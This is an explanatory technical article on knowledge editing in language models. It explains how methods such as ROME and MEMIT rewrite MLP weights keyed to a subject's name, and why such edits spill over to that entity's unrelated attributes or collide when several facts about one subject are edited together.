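# How editing one fact about an entity changes a language model's other facts about it

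## How a language model recalls a fact about an entity, and what it means to edit one

Knowledge editing changes the facts a trained language model states without retraining the whole model. A typical edit makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "New York" instead of "Paris". Many methods do this by rewriting a small share of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers edit models to correct errors and outdated information, and also to learn how models store facts. If changing one fact disturbs another, the two may depend on some of the same parts of the model. Edits have two recurring problems. Other facts about the same entity change when they shouldn't, so the edited model may give the tower's color as New York. And facts that should change with the edit, such as the country the tower is in, often don't. Understanding where either problem could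 come from requires knowing roughly how a model gets from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris".

### From a name to a next token

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). To check whether a model has the fact, they prompt it with the subject and relation and see whether it predicts the object next. An edit replaces the object with a new one, called the edited object, such as New York in this example.

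A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea" into four). Each token has a position in the text, and at each position the model keeps one long vector. The vector starts as a fixed entry for that token and then passes up through a stack of layers, each of which adds two things to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) part. People call $x_i^{\ell}$ the residual vector because each layer only adds to it. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

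Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At every position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, and uses those weights to mix information from them into the current position. The MLP processes each position separately.

The vector a language model computes at each position depends only on the text up to and including that position. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is made of", the vectors at "Tower" are identical at every layer because the prompts are the same up to that word. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives the example of "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is". The model's state at "Mozart's" is the same in both, so nothing computed there can determine whether the answer is Maria or Leopold. When the relation comes first, as in "The color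 of the Eiffel Tower is", the vector at "Tower" can depend on the relation too.

The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Written out for an input $u$, this is a sum:

$$m = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot u)\, v_j$$

Each $k_j$ is a row of the first matrix and each $v_j$ a column of the second. The better the input matches $k_j$, the more of $v_j$ the layer adds. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this is almost exactly the form of a key-value memory, a store in which one finds an entry by matching its key and gets back its value. The paper conjectured that each $k_j$ responds to some pattern in the text and that $v_j$ represents the tokens likely to follow. Later usage shifted a little. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*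 (2025) already treats the activations, the numbers $\sigma(k_j \cdot u)$, as the keys. In work on editing, the key is the whole vector of these activations, which enters the second matrix, and the value is the whole vector that the matrix returns for it. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which are something else.)

### Three steps of recall

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied a GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). Both are now old and small. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of fact triples turned into prompts.

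On their account, early MLP layers first add many attributes of the entity to the vector at the last token of its name, a step called subject enrichment. Information about the relation then moves to the last position of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position use the relation to extract one attribute from the enriched vector. For the Eiffel Tower, the vector at "Tower" would contain information about Paris, France and iron before the model had processed "is located in", and attention heads at the final "in" would then extract Paris.

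The evidence for enrichment rests on a measure called the attributes rate. Applying the model's final output step to a vector from an intermediate layer gives a ranking of tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's vector at layer 40 gave tokens such as Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Geva and colleagues gathered Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, removed common words, and used the remaining tokens as candidate attributes, over a thousand per subject on average. The attributes rate is the share of a vector's 50 top-ranked tokens that appear in that set. At the last subject token, it rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. The averaged starting vectors of the name's tokens scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of the attribute information.

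This measure is generous because it counts words that occur near the subject in Wikipedia, which need not be facts about the subject. For example, GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok. Finding "Paris" in the list also doesn't show whether the vector encodes Paris as the tower's location or only as a loose association. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection onto the vocabulary is approximate, especially in early layers.

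The blocking experiments give stronger evidence because they change the computation and measure the effect. When Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten layers in a row, starting in the early layers of GPT-2, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Next they stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which carry the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the largest drops came in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the entity's attributes do.

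They also looked for the point at which the model extracts the answer. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts and 76.7% of GPT-J's, some attention layer's addition to the last position had the model's final answer as its top token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity's own vector, so attention was doing more than copying that vector's top token. When they gave attention an early version of the entity's vector, from before it was enriched, extraction fell by up to half.

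The MLPs at an entity's name may not be the only place where a model stores facts about that entity. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head encoded the link between subject and attribute in its own weights. These weights act after the name, and editing the MLPs does not change them.

### What later work kept and what it revised

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated this kind of experiment on 17 models. Early MLP layers at the last subject token mattered most in the majority of GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models. However, their methods do not fully agree. In one test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the most influential MLP layers removed 83.55% of the measured effect, while severing the corresponding attention layers removed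 only 8.25%. Choe and colleagues attribute this to attention's ability to route information around a cut, and they base their conclusion on a more complete form of blocking. It seems safe to conclude that the early layers are responsible for recall, but it is less certain whether their MLP or attention components matter more.

To measure how early a model retrieves a fact, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the entity's vector at some layer, so that every higher layer received the same copy, and searched for the lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which agrees with Geva and colleagues about timing. But the vector usually had to pass through several layers, often with gaps between them, before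 the model could retrieve the fact. In about four out of five cases, a different and deeper set of layers could also retrieve it. It remains unclear whether a model uses these alternative layers when nobody is interfering.

The extraction step is also more complicated than the original picture suggested. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the model they mainly studied, Pythia-2.8b, produces an answer by adding up several partial ones. Some attention heads, which they call subject heads, extract the same attributes of an entity whatever relation the prompt specifies. For example, they still promote "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads respond to the relation and promote many countries, regardless of the subject. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the tower's attributes include Paris and iron, and the relation's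 include Pakistan and China. France is in both sets, so it gets the highest total. If so, attributes irrelevant to the prompt always have a small effect on the output, even in an unedited model.

An entity's vector could also hold all of its attributes without the MLP storing any of them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer can recall $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects using vectors of only $6R\log N + 1$ numbers. In their construction, the subject's vector contains one block per relation, each holding an attribute, and the MLP selects the block for the relation in question. Small models trained on artificial facts learned a similar solution. The MLP, with its weights frozen, even worked on entirely new facts once the researchers reset the subject vectors to match. These toy models show that attributes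 can share a vector and remain separable, but experiments are needed to establish whether they do so in real models.

### Lookup at the name or lookup on demand

In the enrichment account, a model retrieves an entity's attributes before it has processed the question. In the rival account, query-dependent retrieval, the vector at the name does little more than identify the entity, and the model retrieves the fact only once it has the relation, using weights that act at the relation's tokens or at the last position. The accounts differ on what should happen when someone edits weights that act on the name. If the vector at "Tower" already contains the attributes, the edit changes a vector that every later question relies on. The tower's color, height and builder could all change, depending on how separable they are. If the vector only identifies the tower, the edit leaves the weights that hold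 its color and height untouched, and those answers should stay the same as long as the vector still identifies the same tower. The old location would also remain in the weights used later and compete with the new one. An edit that spoiled the identification, however, would damage every answer at once. Since spillover can occur under either account, telling them apart requires checking which attributes change and what they change to.

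The evidence for later lookup is uneven in quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, scrambled the relation's tokens and then restored the model's internal activations one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring those at the last relation token helped far more than restoring any others. But that token was also the last one in the prompt, where all the information has to converge on either account. Much the same objection applies to the finding in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) that the last position of a Mistral-7B model yields words for the relation in the middle layers and the correct object only near the top. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, provide stronger evidence. They searched for the MLP units behind a fact, using several wordings of the same query. For 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b, the units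 differed between wordings under each of three search methods, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed storage place per fact.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as real actors starring in made-up films, then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at chosen token positions. Swapping them in at the first entity and the last token restored nearly all the new knowledge, while swapping them in everywhere else restored almost none. Sometimes one of the two positions was enough, and the last token alone worked much better in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The enrichment account came from work on GPT-2 and GPT-J, so it may describe older models better than newer ones, although facts learned in fine-tuning may not behave like facts learned in the original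 training.

Most researchers now accept some mixture of these accounts. Yu and colleagues find that in Llama 2 7B, enrichment and extraction happen first at the name and then again at the relation and last positions, where deeper layers combine Mozart's features with "mother" to give "Maria". Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, likewise describe recall as spread over the subject, the relation and the last token.

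### Four outcomes of an edit

The best-known editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and PMET, follow the enrichment account and change MLP weights that act at the last subject token. ROME, for instance, rewrites the second matrix of one MLP so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" returns a value that leads the model to output "New York". After such an edit, four things can happen to the model's facts about the tower.

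| Prompt | Before the edit | After the edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Paris | New York | The target changes |
| The color of the Eiffel Tower is | brown | New York | An unrelated attribute changes (spillover) |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France | the United States | An entailed fact changes (propagation) |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France | France | An entailed fact stays put |

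The color example is from *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which found that edited models tend to give the edited object even when the prompt asks about something unrelated. Liu and colleagues describe a subtler kind of spillover. After an edit makes the footballer Marco Reus a British citizen, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also become British.

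An edited model can place the Eiffel Tower in New York, as intended, but still give its country as France and wrongly give its color as "New York". The line between spillover and propagation is not always sharp, because it depends on what follows from the edit. New York is in the United States, so the tower's country should change, but its color should not. The edited triple does not settle whether the tower would still have a French builder. A wrong answer can also pass for propagation. If the edited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" with "New York", the answer has changed, but not to the United States, and a test that checked only whether "France" had gone would count it as a success.

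## Why an edit keyed to the subject acts on every relation

The vector at "Tower" can't depend on the words that follow it, so an edit that acts there must change it in the same way whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's location, color or builder. The algebra of ROME, MEMIT and PMET shows how large the change is, which prompts it doesn't affect, and what goes wrong when someone edits two facts about one entity.

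### Choosing a key and a value

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test an idea about where models store facts. They first added random noise to the tokens of a subject's name, which lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Then they restored some of the model's internal states to their values without the noise. Restoring the vector at the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention outputs. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject at this token, and conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact. So ROME edits the MLP of just one layer (layer 18 in GPT-2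 XL).

The method treats that MLP's second matrix, $W$, as the memory, and inserts one new pair of key and value, $k_*$ and $v_*$. The key has to represent the subject. To find it, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name, records the activations that enter $W$ at the last subject token, and averages them:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(p_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the name and each $p_j$ is a short random prefix that the model generated. (The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes, and its appendix 20.) The averaging is meant to make the edit work in many contexts, and it raises ROME's overall score on CounterFact slightly, from 86.1 without prefixes to 89.2. Since none of the prefixes states the relation, the key contains no information about which fact the edit concerns.

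The relation enters only through the value. ROME searches for a vector $z$ that, when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token, makes the model predict the edited object $o_*$:

$$v_* = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o_* \mid p_j + q\right] \; + \; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z\left[\,\cdot \mid s \text{ is a}\right] \,\|\, P\left[\,\cdot \mid s \text{ is a}\right]\right)$$

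In this formula, $q$ is the prompt for the fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", $P_z$ gives the model's predictions with $z$ in place, and $P$ gives its ordinary predictions. The first term falls as the edited object becomes more likely. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a". Meng and colleagues added it to prevent what they call essence drift, in which the edit also changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. The search stops after 20 steps, or earlier if the loss falls to 0.05, which requires a probability of about 95% for the edited object.

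The penalty covers only one prompt about the subject, so a change that shows up when someone asks about the tower's color, but not after "is a", doesn't increase the penalty. Even the subject's type can drift despite the penalty. After ROME had made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated one sample in which Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

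### The weight change

With the pair in hand, ROME looks for a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible. Suppose the layer already stores keys $K$ and values $V$, one pair per column, and that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to them. The problem is then

$$\min_{W'} \; \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

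Because $W$ is the best fit without the constraint, it satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The constraint adds one term, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers: $W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ and then choosing $\Lambda$ so that $W'k_* = v_*$ gives the ROME edit:

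$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The added part is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. To see what it does, apply it to an arbitrary key $k$:

$$(W' - W)\,k = g(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit adds the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, for every key $k$, scaled by a factor $g(k)$ that depends only on the key. This factor is 1 for $k_*$ and 0 for any key orthogonal to $k_*$ under the inner product defined by $C^{-1}$.

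The matrix $C$ determines how similarity between keys is measured. Nobody knows which keys a model has memorized, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 activations, taken from all tokens in a sample of Wikipedia articles, not only names. $C$ is large in directions where keys are often large, and $C^{-1}$ is small in those directions, so the edit depends mainly on what is unusual about the subject's key.

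A small example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Let keys have two coordinates, the first large in most text and the second rarely so, with

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = (3, 1)$$

Another subject has the key $(3, 0)$. Without $C$, the edit would apply to that subject at 9/10 of its full strength, because the two keys have the same large first coordinate. With $C$, it applies at $0.09/1.09$, or about 8%, of its full strength.

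This protection works between subjects, but it can't separate two facts about the edited subject if both prompts produce the same key, because $g(k)$ is then the same for both.

### MEMIT spreads the change over layers and edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, adapted the approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, starts from a target for the residual vector at the last subject token. For each edit $i$ it searches for a vector $z_i$ which, placed at that token after some layer $L$, makes the model predict the edited object. It then changes the MLPs in several layers up to $L$ so that together they produce $z_i$. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. If $x_i^{L}$ is the vector that the model currently has at that point, layer $\ell$ takes on the share

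$$r_i^{\ell} = \frac{z_i - x_i^{L}}{L - \ell + 1}$$

MEMIT edits the first of the six layers to close a sixth of the gap. It then runs the model again and edits the next layer to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer, which it edits to close all that is left.

Within a layer, MEMIT handles all the edits together. It places their keys in the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and their shares in the columns of $R$, and changes the weights by

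$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ (typically 15,000). A larger $\lambda$ favors the old memories over the new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same two aims of preserving old associations and memorizing new ones. The difference is that ROME insists on the new association exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the total error and may miss each of its targets by a bit. On 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded in 98.9% of cases, against 50.2% for ROME applied one edit at a time. For small numbers of edits, ROME carried over better to paraphrases, which Meng and colleagues put down to its strict constraint.

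Using more layers doesn't make the edit more selective about relations, because the vector each of the six layers receives at the name is still the same for every relation. PMET has the same problem because it uses the same kind of key, although it also takes the attention output into account when it computes its targets.

### One change, read by many questions

An edit might change the footballer Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. The key at the last token of "Messi" is the same in "Messi's native language is" and "Messi's club is", so the edit adds the same vector in both prompts. That vector may be scaled by a factor other than 1, because the key in a given prompt differs somewhat from the average key over random prefixes, a distinction that *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) makes explicit. But the factor is the same for both prompts.

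The model's answer depends on how the later layers use the changed vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit adds 5 units along a direction that stands for China. Suppose also that each relation has a "reader", a set of attention heads that turns the vector at "Messi" into scores for possible answers. The reader for "club" gives Barcelona a score of 1.5 and a Chinese club 0.4 for each unit of China in the vector.

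| Relation | Old answer and its score | Score per China unit for the rival answer | Rival's score after the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | Spanish, 2.4 | 0.8 (Chinese) | 4.0 | Chinese |
| Club | Barcelona, 1.5 | 0.4 (a Chinese club) | 2.0 | A Chinese club |
| Position | Forward, 1.5 | 0.1 (China) | 0.5 | Forward |

All three readers received the same 5 units. The language changes as intended. The club also changes, by 2.0 against 1.5, although being a native speaker of Chinese doesn't imply playing for a Chinese club. Messi's position stays the same because its reader hardly responds to the China direction.

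A smaller edit would have done less damage. At 3.5 units, Chinese would score 2.8, above Spanish, while the Chinese club would score 1.4, below Barcelona. But ROME's search continues until the edited object is nearly certain or the steps run out. The penalty on "Messi is a" doesn't help either if the model still continues with "footballer".

The real calculation is more complicated than this example. Later layers are non-linear, the optimized vector rarely lines up with a single meaningful direction, and some of what it contains may not affect any answer. The algebra guarantees only that the whole change is present for every relation that follows the name. How often the change alters an unrelated answer has to be measured. The example also doesn't assume that Messi's club was stored at his name, since a large enough addition there could also override a fact that the model looks up later.

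### When relation words come before the name

"The native language of Messi is" and "The club of Messi is" put the relation before the name, so the two keys may differ. In principle, an edit could use this difference to distinguish relations, but ROME and MEMIT don't. They average the key over random prefixes so that the edit depends as little as possible on what comes before the name.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the average distance between the keys of 100 facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When all the facts concerned one person and had the form "John Smith's father is Bob", the distance was 0.0, as it must be. When they had the form "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob", it was 10.5. When the facts concerned 100 different people, the distance was 25.8 for the first form and 26.2 for the second. Relation words before the name therefore moved the key about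 40% as far as changing the person did.

The edit doesn't necessarily lose 40% of its strength, because $g(k)$ depends on the direction in which the key moves, and $C^{-1}$ gives great weight to rare directions. In the invented example with two coordinates, suppose that different wording shifts the subject's key from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 0.6)$. The two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that they point the same way, yet $g$ falls to $0.69/1.09$, or about 63%. The edit can therefore act with quite different strengths on two prompts whose keys are nearly the same by cosine similarity.

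This sensitivity also affects the fact that the edit was supposed to change. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compares the subject's key in an editing prompt and in a rephrased version, for layers 5 to 25 and 500 edits, and links ROME's poor generalization at higher layers to drift in the key. Changes to the name matter more than added context. In tests reported in *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024), ROME's success rate fell by 39% when the prompt used another expression for the subject, by 87% when the words of the name were out of order, and by 10.2% when the prompt included a long stretch of random context. The edit is tied to a particular key, so it affects an entity only to the extent that the entity's name produces that key.

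A name at the start of the input is an extreme case. The first token can attend only to itself, and in some models its activations are quite unlike those of later tokens. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces a class of ROME failures, in which one edit ruins the whole model, to subjects that consist of only that token. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenizers start every input with a special token.

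### Two values for one key

If every relation of a subject shares a key, then edits to several of them should interfere with each other, even when each would work on its own. A matrix returns one output for each input, so it can't return one value for Messi's key to make him speak Chinese and another to make him a goalkeeper. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) extends ROME's strict constraint to a batch of edits, requiring $W'k_i = v_i$ for every edit $i$. These equations have no solution when two edits have the same key but different values.

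MEMIT always has a solution, but it is a compromise. Suppose $B$ edits share the key $k$ and call for the changes $r_1, \dots, r_B$. Putting these into MEMIT's formula gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{Bc}{1 + Bc}\;\bar r, \qquad c = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the requested changes. Each edit gets at most its share of an average. In the invented Messi example, let a second edit ask for 5 units along a "goalkeeper" direction. The best that MEMIT can do is to add 2.5 units of each. Chinese then scores 2.0, which is less than the 2.4 for Spanish, and the language edit fails. With ten unrelated edits, each would get half a unit.

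The original MEMIT paper's definition of a conflict didn't cover this problem. The definition ruled out batches that assign two objects to the same subject and relation, such as two sports for Michael Jordan, but allowed any number of relations for one subject. The standard test data, CounterFact, didn't expose the problem either, because its 21,919 records cover 20,391 different subjects, so few subjects have more than one record.

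Dong and colleagues built two datasets to isolate the effect. In the first, they took 100 relations that Wikidata records for people, with one object each, and attached them all to the name John Smith. In the second, they attached the same relations and objects to 100 different names. MEMIT's success rate stayed close to 100% with different names, however many edits it made together, but with one name it dropped sharply at two edits and was below 50% at ten.

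Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, computes a single value for all the edits to a subject. In place of a separate search for each fact, it minimizes the sum of the losses:

$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{j} -\log P_v\left[o_j \mid s, r_j\right]$$

The sum runs over the subject's edits, with relations $r_j$ and edited objects $o_j$. In the Messi example, this search could find the vector with 5 units of China and 5 of goalkeeper, which satisfies both readers, where MEMIT averages two vectors that satisfy one reader each. At batch sizes where MEMIT's success was around 50%, MEMIT-Merge stayed above 90%. At 100 edits it was well ahead but far from perfect:

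| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Two more results support the colliding-keys explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, which doesn't use subject keys, did about equally well with one subject and with many (0.67 and 0.73 in Llama-3-8B, 0.52 and 0.47 in GPT-J), so a hundred facts about one person aren't simply harder to learn. Dong and colleagues also compared batches with average key distances of about 0, 10 and 25, and found that success rose with the distance. The middle group is the most informative because it still concerns a single person. Only the wording changed, putting the relation before the name, and the edits interfered less.

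MEMIT's specificity scores in these experiments could easily mislead, because they were nearly perfect with one subject (between 0.98 and 1.00) and higher than with many subjects. Dong and colleagues infer that most of the edits had failed and so had changed little. The specificity questions were also about other people and the capital of America, never about John Smith's remaining attributes. How much a joint value disturbs those attributes is a separate question, as is what its success implies about storage.

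### Later edits disturb earlier ones

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* that making the edits one after another doesn't avoid the collision. They built a benchmark, S2RKE, from the public knowledge base YAGO. It contains 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, including people, buildings, organizations and places. Each subject has at least three edits, and the average is 4.9, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. For example, the edits to the 2012 film *Double Xposure* change its location, year and running time.

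They first applied MEMIT to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject, keeping the total number of edits fixed. With more edits per subject, success on the edited facts and their paraphrases fell, while scores for other subjects and the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. They then compared six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods showed little difference, but they were less successful to begin with, which left less room for a decline.

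To establish that the later edits were the cause, Duan and colleagues tested the first edit in a sequence after the last one. The last edit concerned either the same subject as the first or a different one. The first edit scored much lower when the two shared a subject.

The algebra explains why a second edit to the same subject can undo the first, but it doesn't make this inevitable. A second ROME edit with the same key replaces the stored value. The search for the new value runs in the already edited model, so the result could in principle preserve the first edit while adding the second. But the objective has no term for preserving the first edit. It scores the new object and, in ROME, the continuation of "is a", so any part of the earlier change that interferes with these may be lost.

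Duan and colleagues also measured the keys directly in pairs of MEMIT edits to GPT-J. When both edits had the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. On its own, this is weaker evidence than Dong and colleagues' comparison of wordings, because two facts about one subject have more in common than a key, but the two experiments support the same conclusion. The problem is still open, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) lists edits to several relations of one subject among the main difficulties of current methods.

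### Edits recalled only in their original wording

A joint value can satisfy several relations at once, but only by a small margin. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, edited S2RKE facts into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT-Merge. The edited model gave the new answer 99.2% of the time on declarative prompts like those used for the edits, but 75.5% of the time on questions that included an instruction, such as a request for a short answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.1% on these instructed questions.

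In one case, four edits placed Nigeria's Imo State in Merthyr Tydfil, Wales, made Metz its capital, and set its longitude to 17 and its latitude to 48. When asked where Imo State was, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge answered Poland, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. The edited coordinates are in Central Europe, so they may have influenced the answer, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

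Liu and colleagues' explanation compares two quantities. The first is how much random noise one can add to the edited value before the model stops reliably giving the edited object. In Qwen2.5-7B this tolerance averaged 92.9 for single edits but only 23.3 for joint ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 10.2 to 1.7. They attribute the drop to the need to satisfy several relations whose gradients are nearly perpendicular (cosine similarities were only 0.04 to 0.08 in Qwen). Perpendicular gradients don't oppose each other, which helps explain why a joint value exists, but each added relation narrows the range of vectors that work.

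The second quantity is how much the edit's contribution changes when the wording does. For Qwen it averaged 26.1, slightly more than the joint tolerance of 23.3. Yet the subject's keys were very similar across statements, questions and instructions (cosine 0.88 to 0.92). Liu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to $C$ and call this the covariance trap. Because $C^{-1}$ magnifies rare directions, it can turn a slight shift in the key into a large change in the output, as in the two-coordinate example above. When they replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the change fell to 17.4.

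The comparison of averages can't fully explain the failure. Liu and colleagues describe it as a deterministic result of exceeding the tolerance. If it were, most of the instructed questions should have failed, but three quarters succeeded. Random noise also differs from the particular shift that a new wording causes. In Llama, the identity matrix lowered the change only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7.

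The practical results are stronger. Their method, RoSE, drops $C$ and also optimizes the value over eight wordings of each relation. On instructed questions, it raised success to 86.7% in Qwen and 87.3% in Llama, while scores on unrelated facts fell by half a point or less. They argue that $C$ is hardly needed to protect other subjects, since the keys of different subjects are already almost perpendicular. That is true of most pairs, but not of closely related subjects. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of around 0.5. When RoSE edited the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the answer for the iPhone 11 changed too. The same happened with MEMIT-Merge, which keeps $C$.

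Single edits hold up much better under new wordings, which is probably why earlier work missed the problem. Liu and colleagues attribute this robustness to the edits' very large tolerance rather than to precision. They think the model has overfitted to the one new fact and tends to produce the edited object whenever the subject comes up.

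## How much an edit changes unrelated attributes of the same entity

On the standard test, ROME does little damage to a model's other knowledge. Meng and colleagues reported that specificity scores fell from 78.1 to 75.4 for GPT-2 XL after an edit, and from 83.0 to 78.9 for GPT-J. Scores were far lower when later researchers tested edited models on other attributes of the edited entity. In one such test, GPT-J's score fell from 79.7 to 11.9.

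### A test about other entities

The high scores come from CounterFact. Each CounterFact record pairs an edit with ten "neighborhood" prompts, which test the same relation for other subjects that share the edited fact's original object. If the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to New York, one of these prompts could be "The Louvre Museum is located in". The model passes if it still gives Paris a higher probability than New York. The Neighborhood Score is the percentage of prompts it passes.

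Meng and colleagues expected an edit to do most of its damage to facts about similar subjects. They were right about fine-tuning, which installed every edit when applied to one layer of GPT-J but cut the Neighborhood Score, a measure of how well facts about similar subjects survive, to 10.3. An older dataset, zsRE, checked one unrelated fact from a huge pool. Its specificity score was 24.2 both before and after ROME's edits, so it detected almost no damage.

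ROME largely avoids damaging facts about other entities because their names usually produce quite different keys. Prompts about the edited entity receive the full edit, but the neighborhood test includes none of them, so it measures subject specificity and not relation specificity.

Meng and colleagues may even have counted spillover as a success in some of their other evidence for ROME. They changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. After ROME's edit, the model wrote that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine", and they took this as a sign that the edit generalized well. After a constrained form of fine-tuning, the model still credited him with discovering radium, which they took as a failure to generalize.

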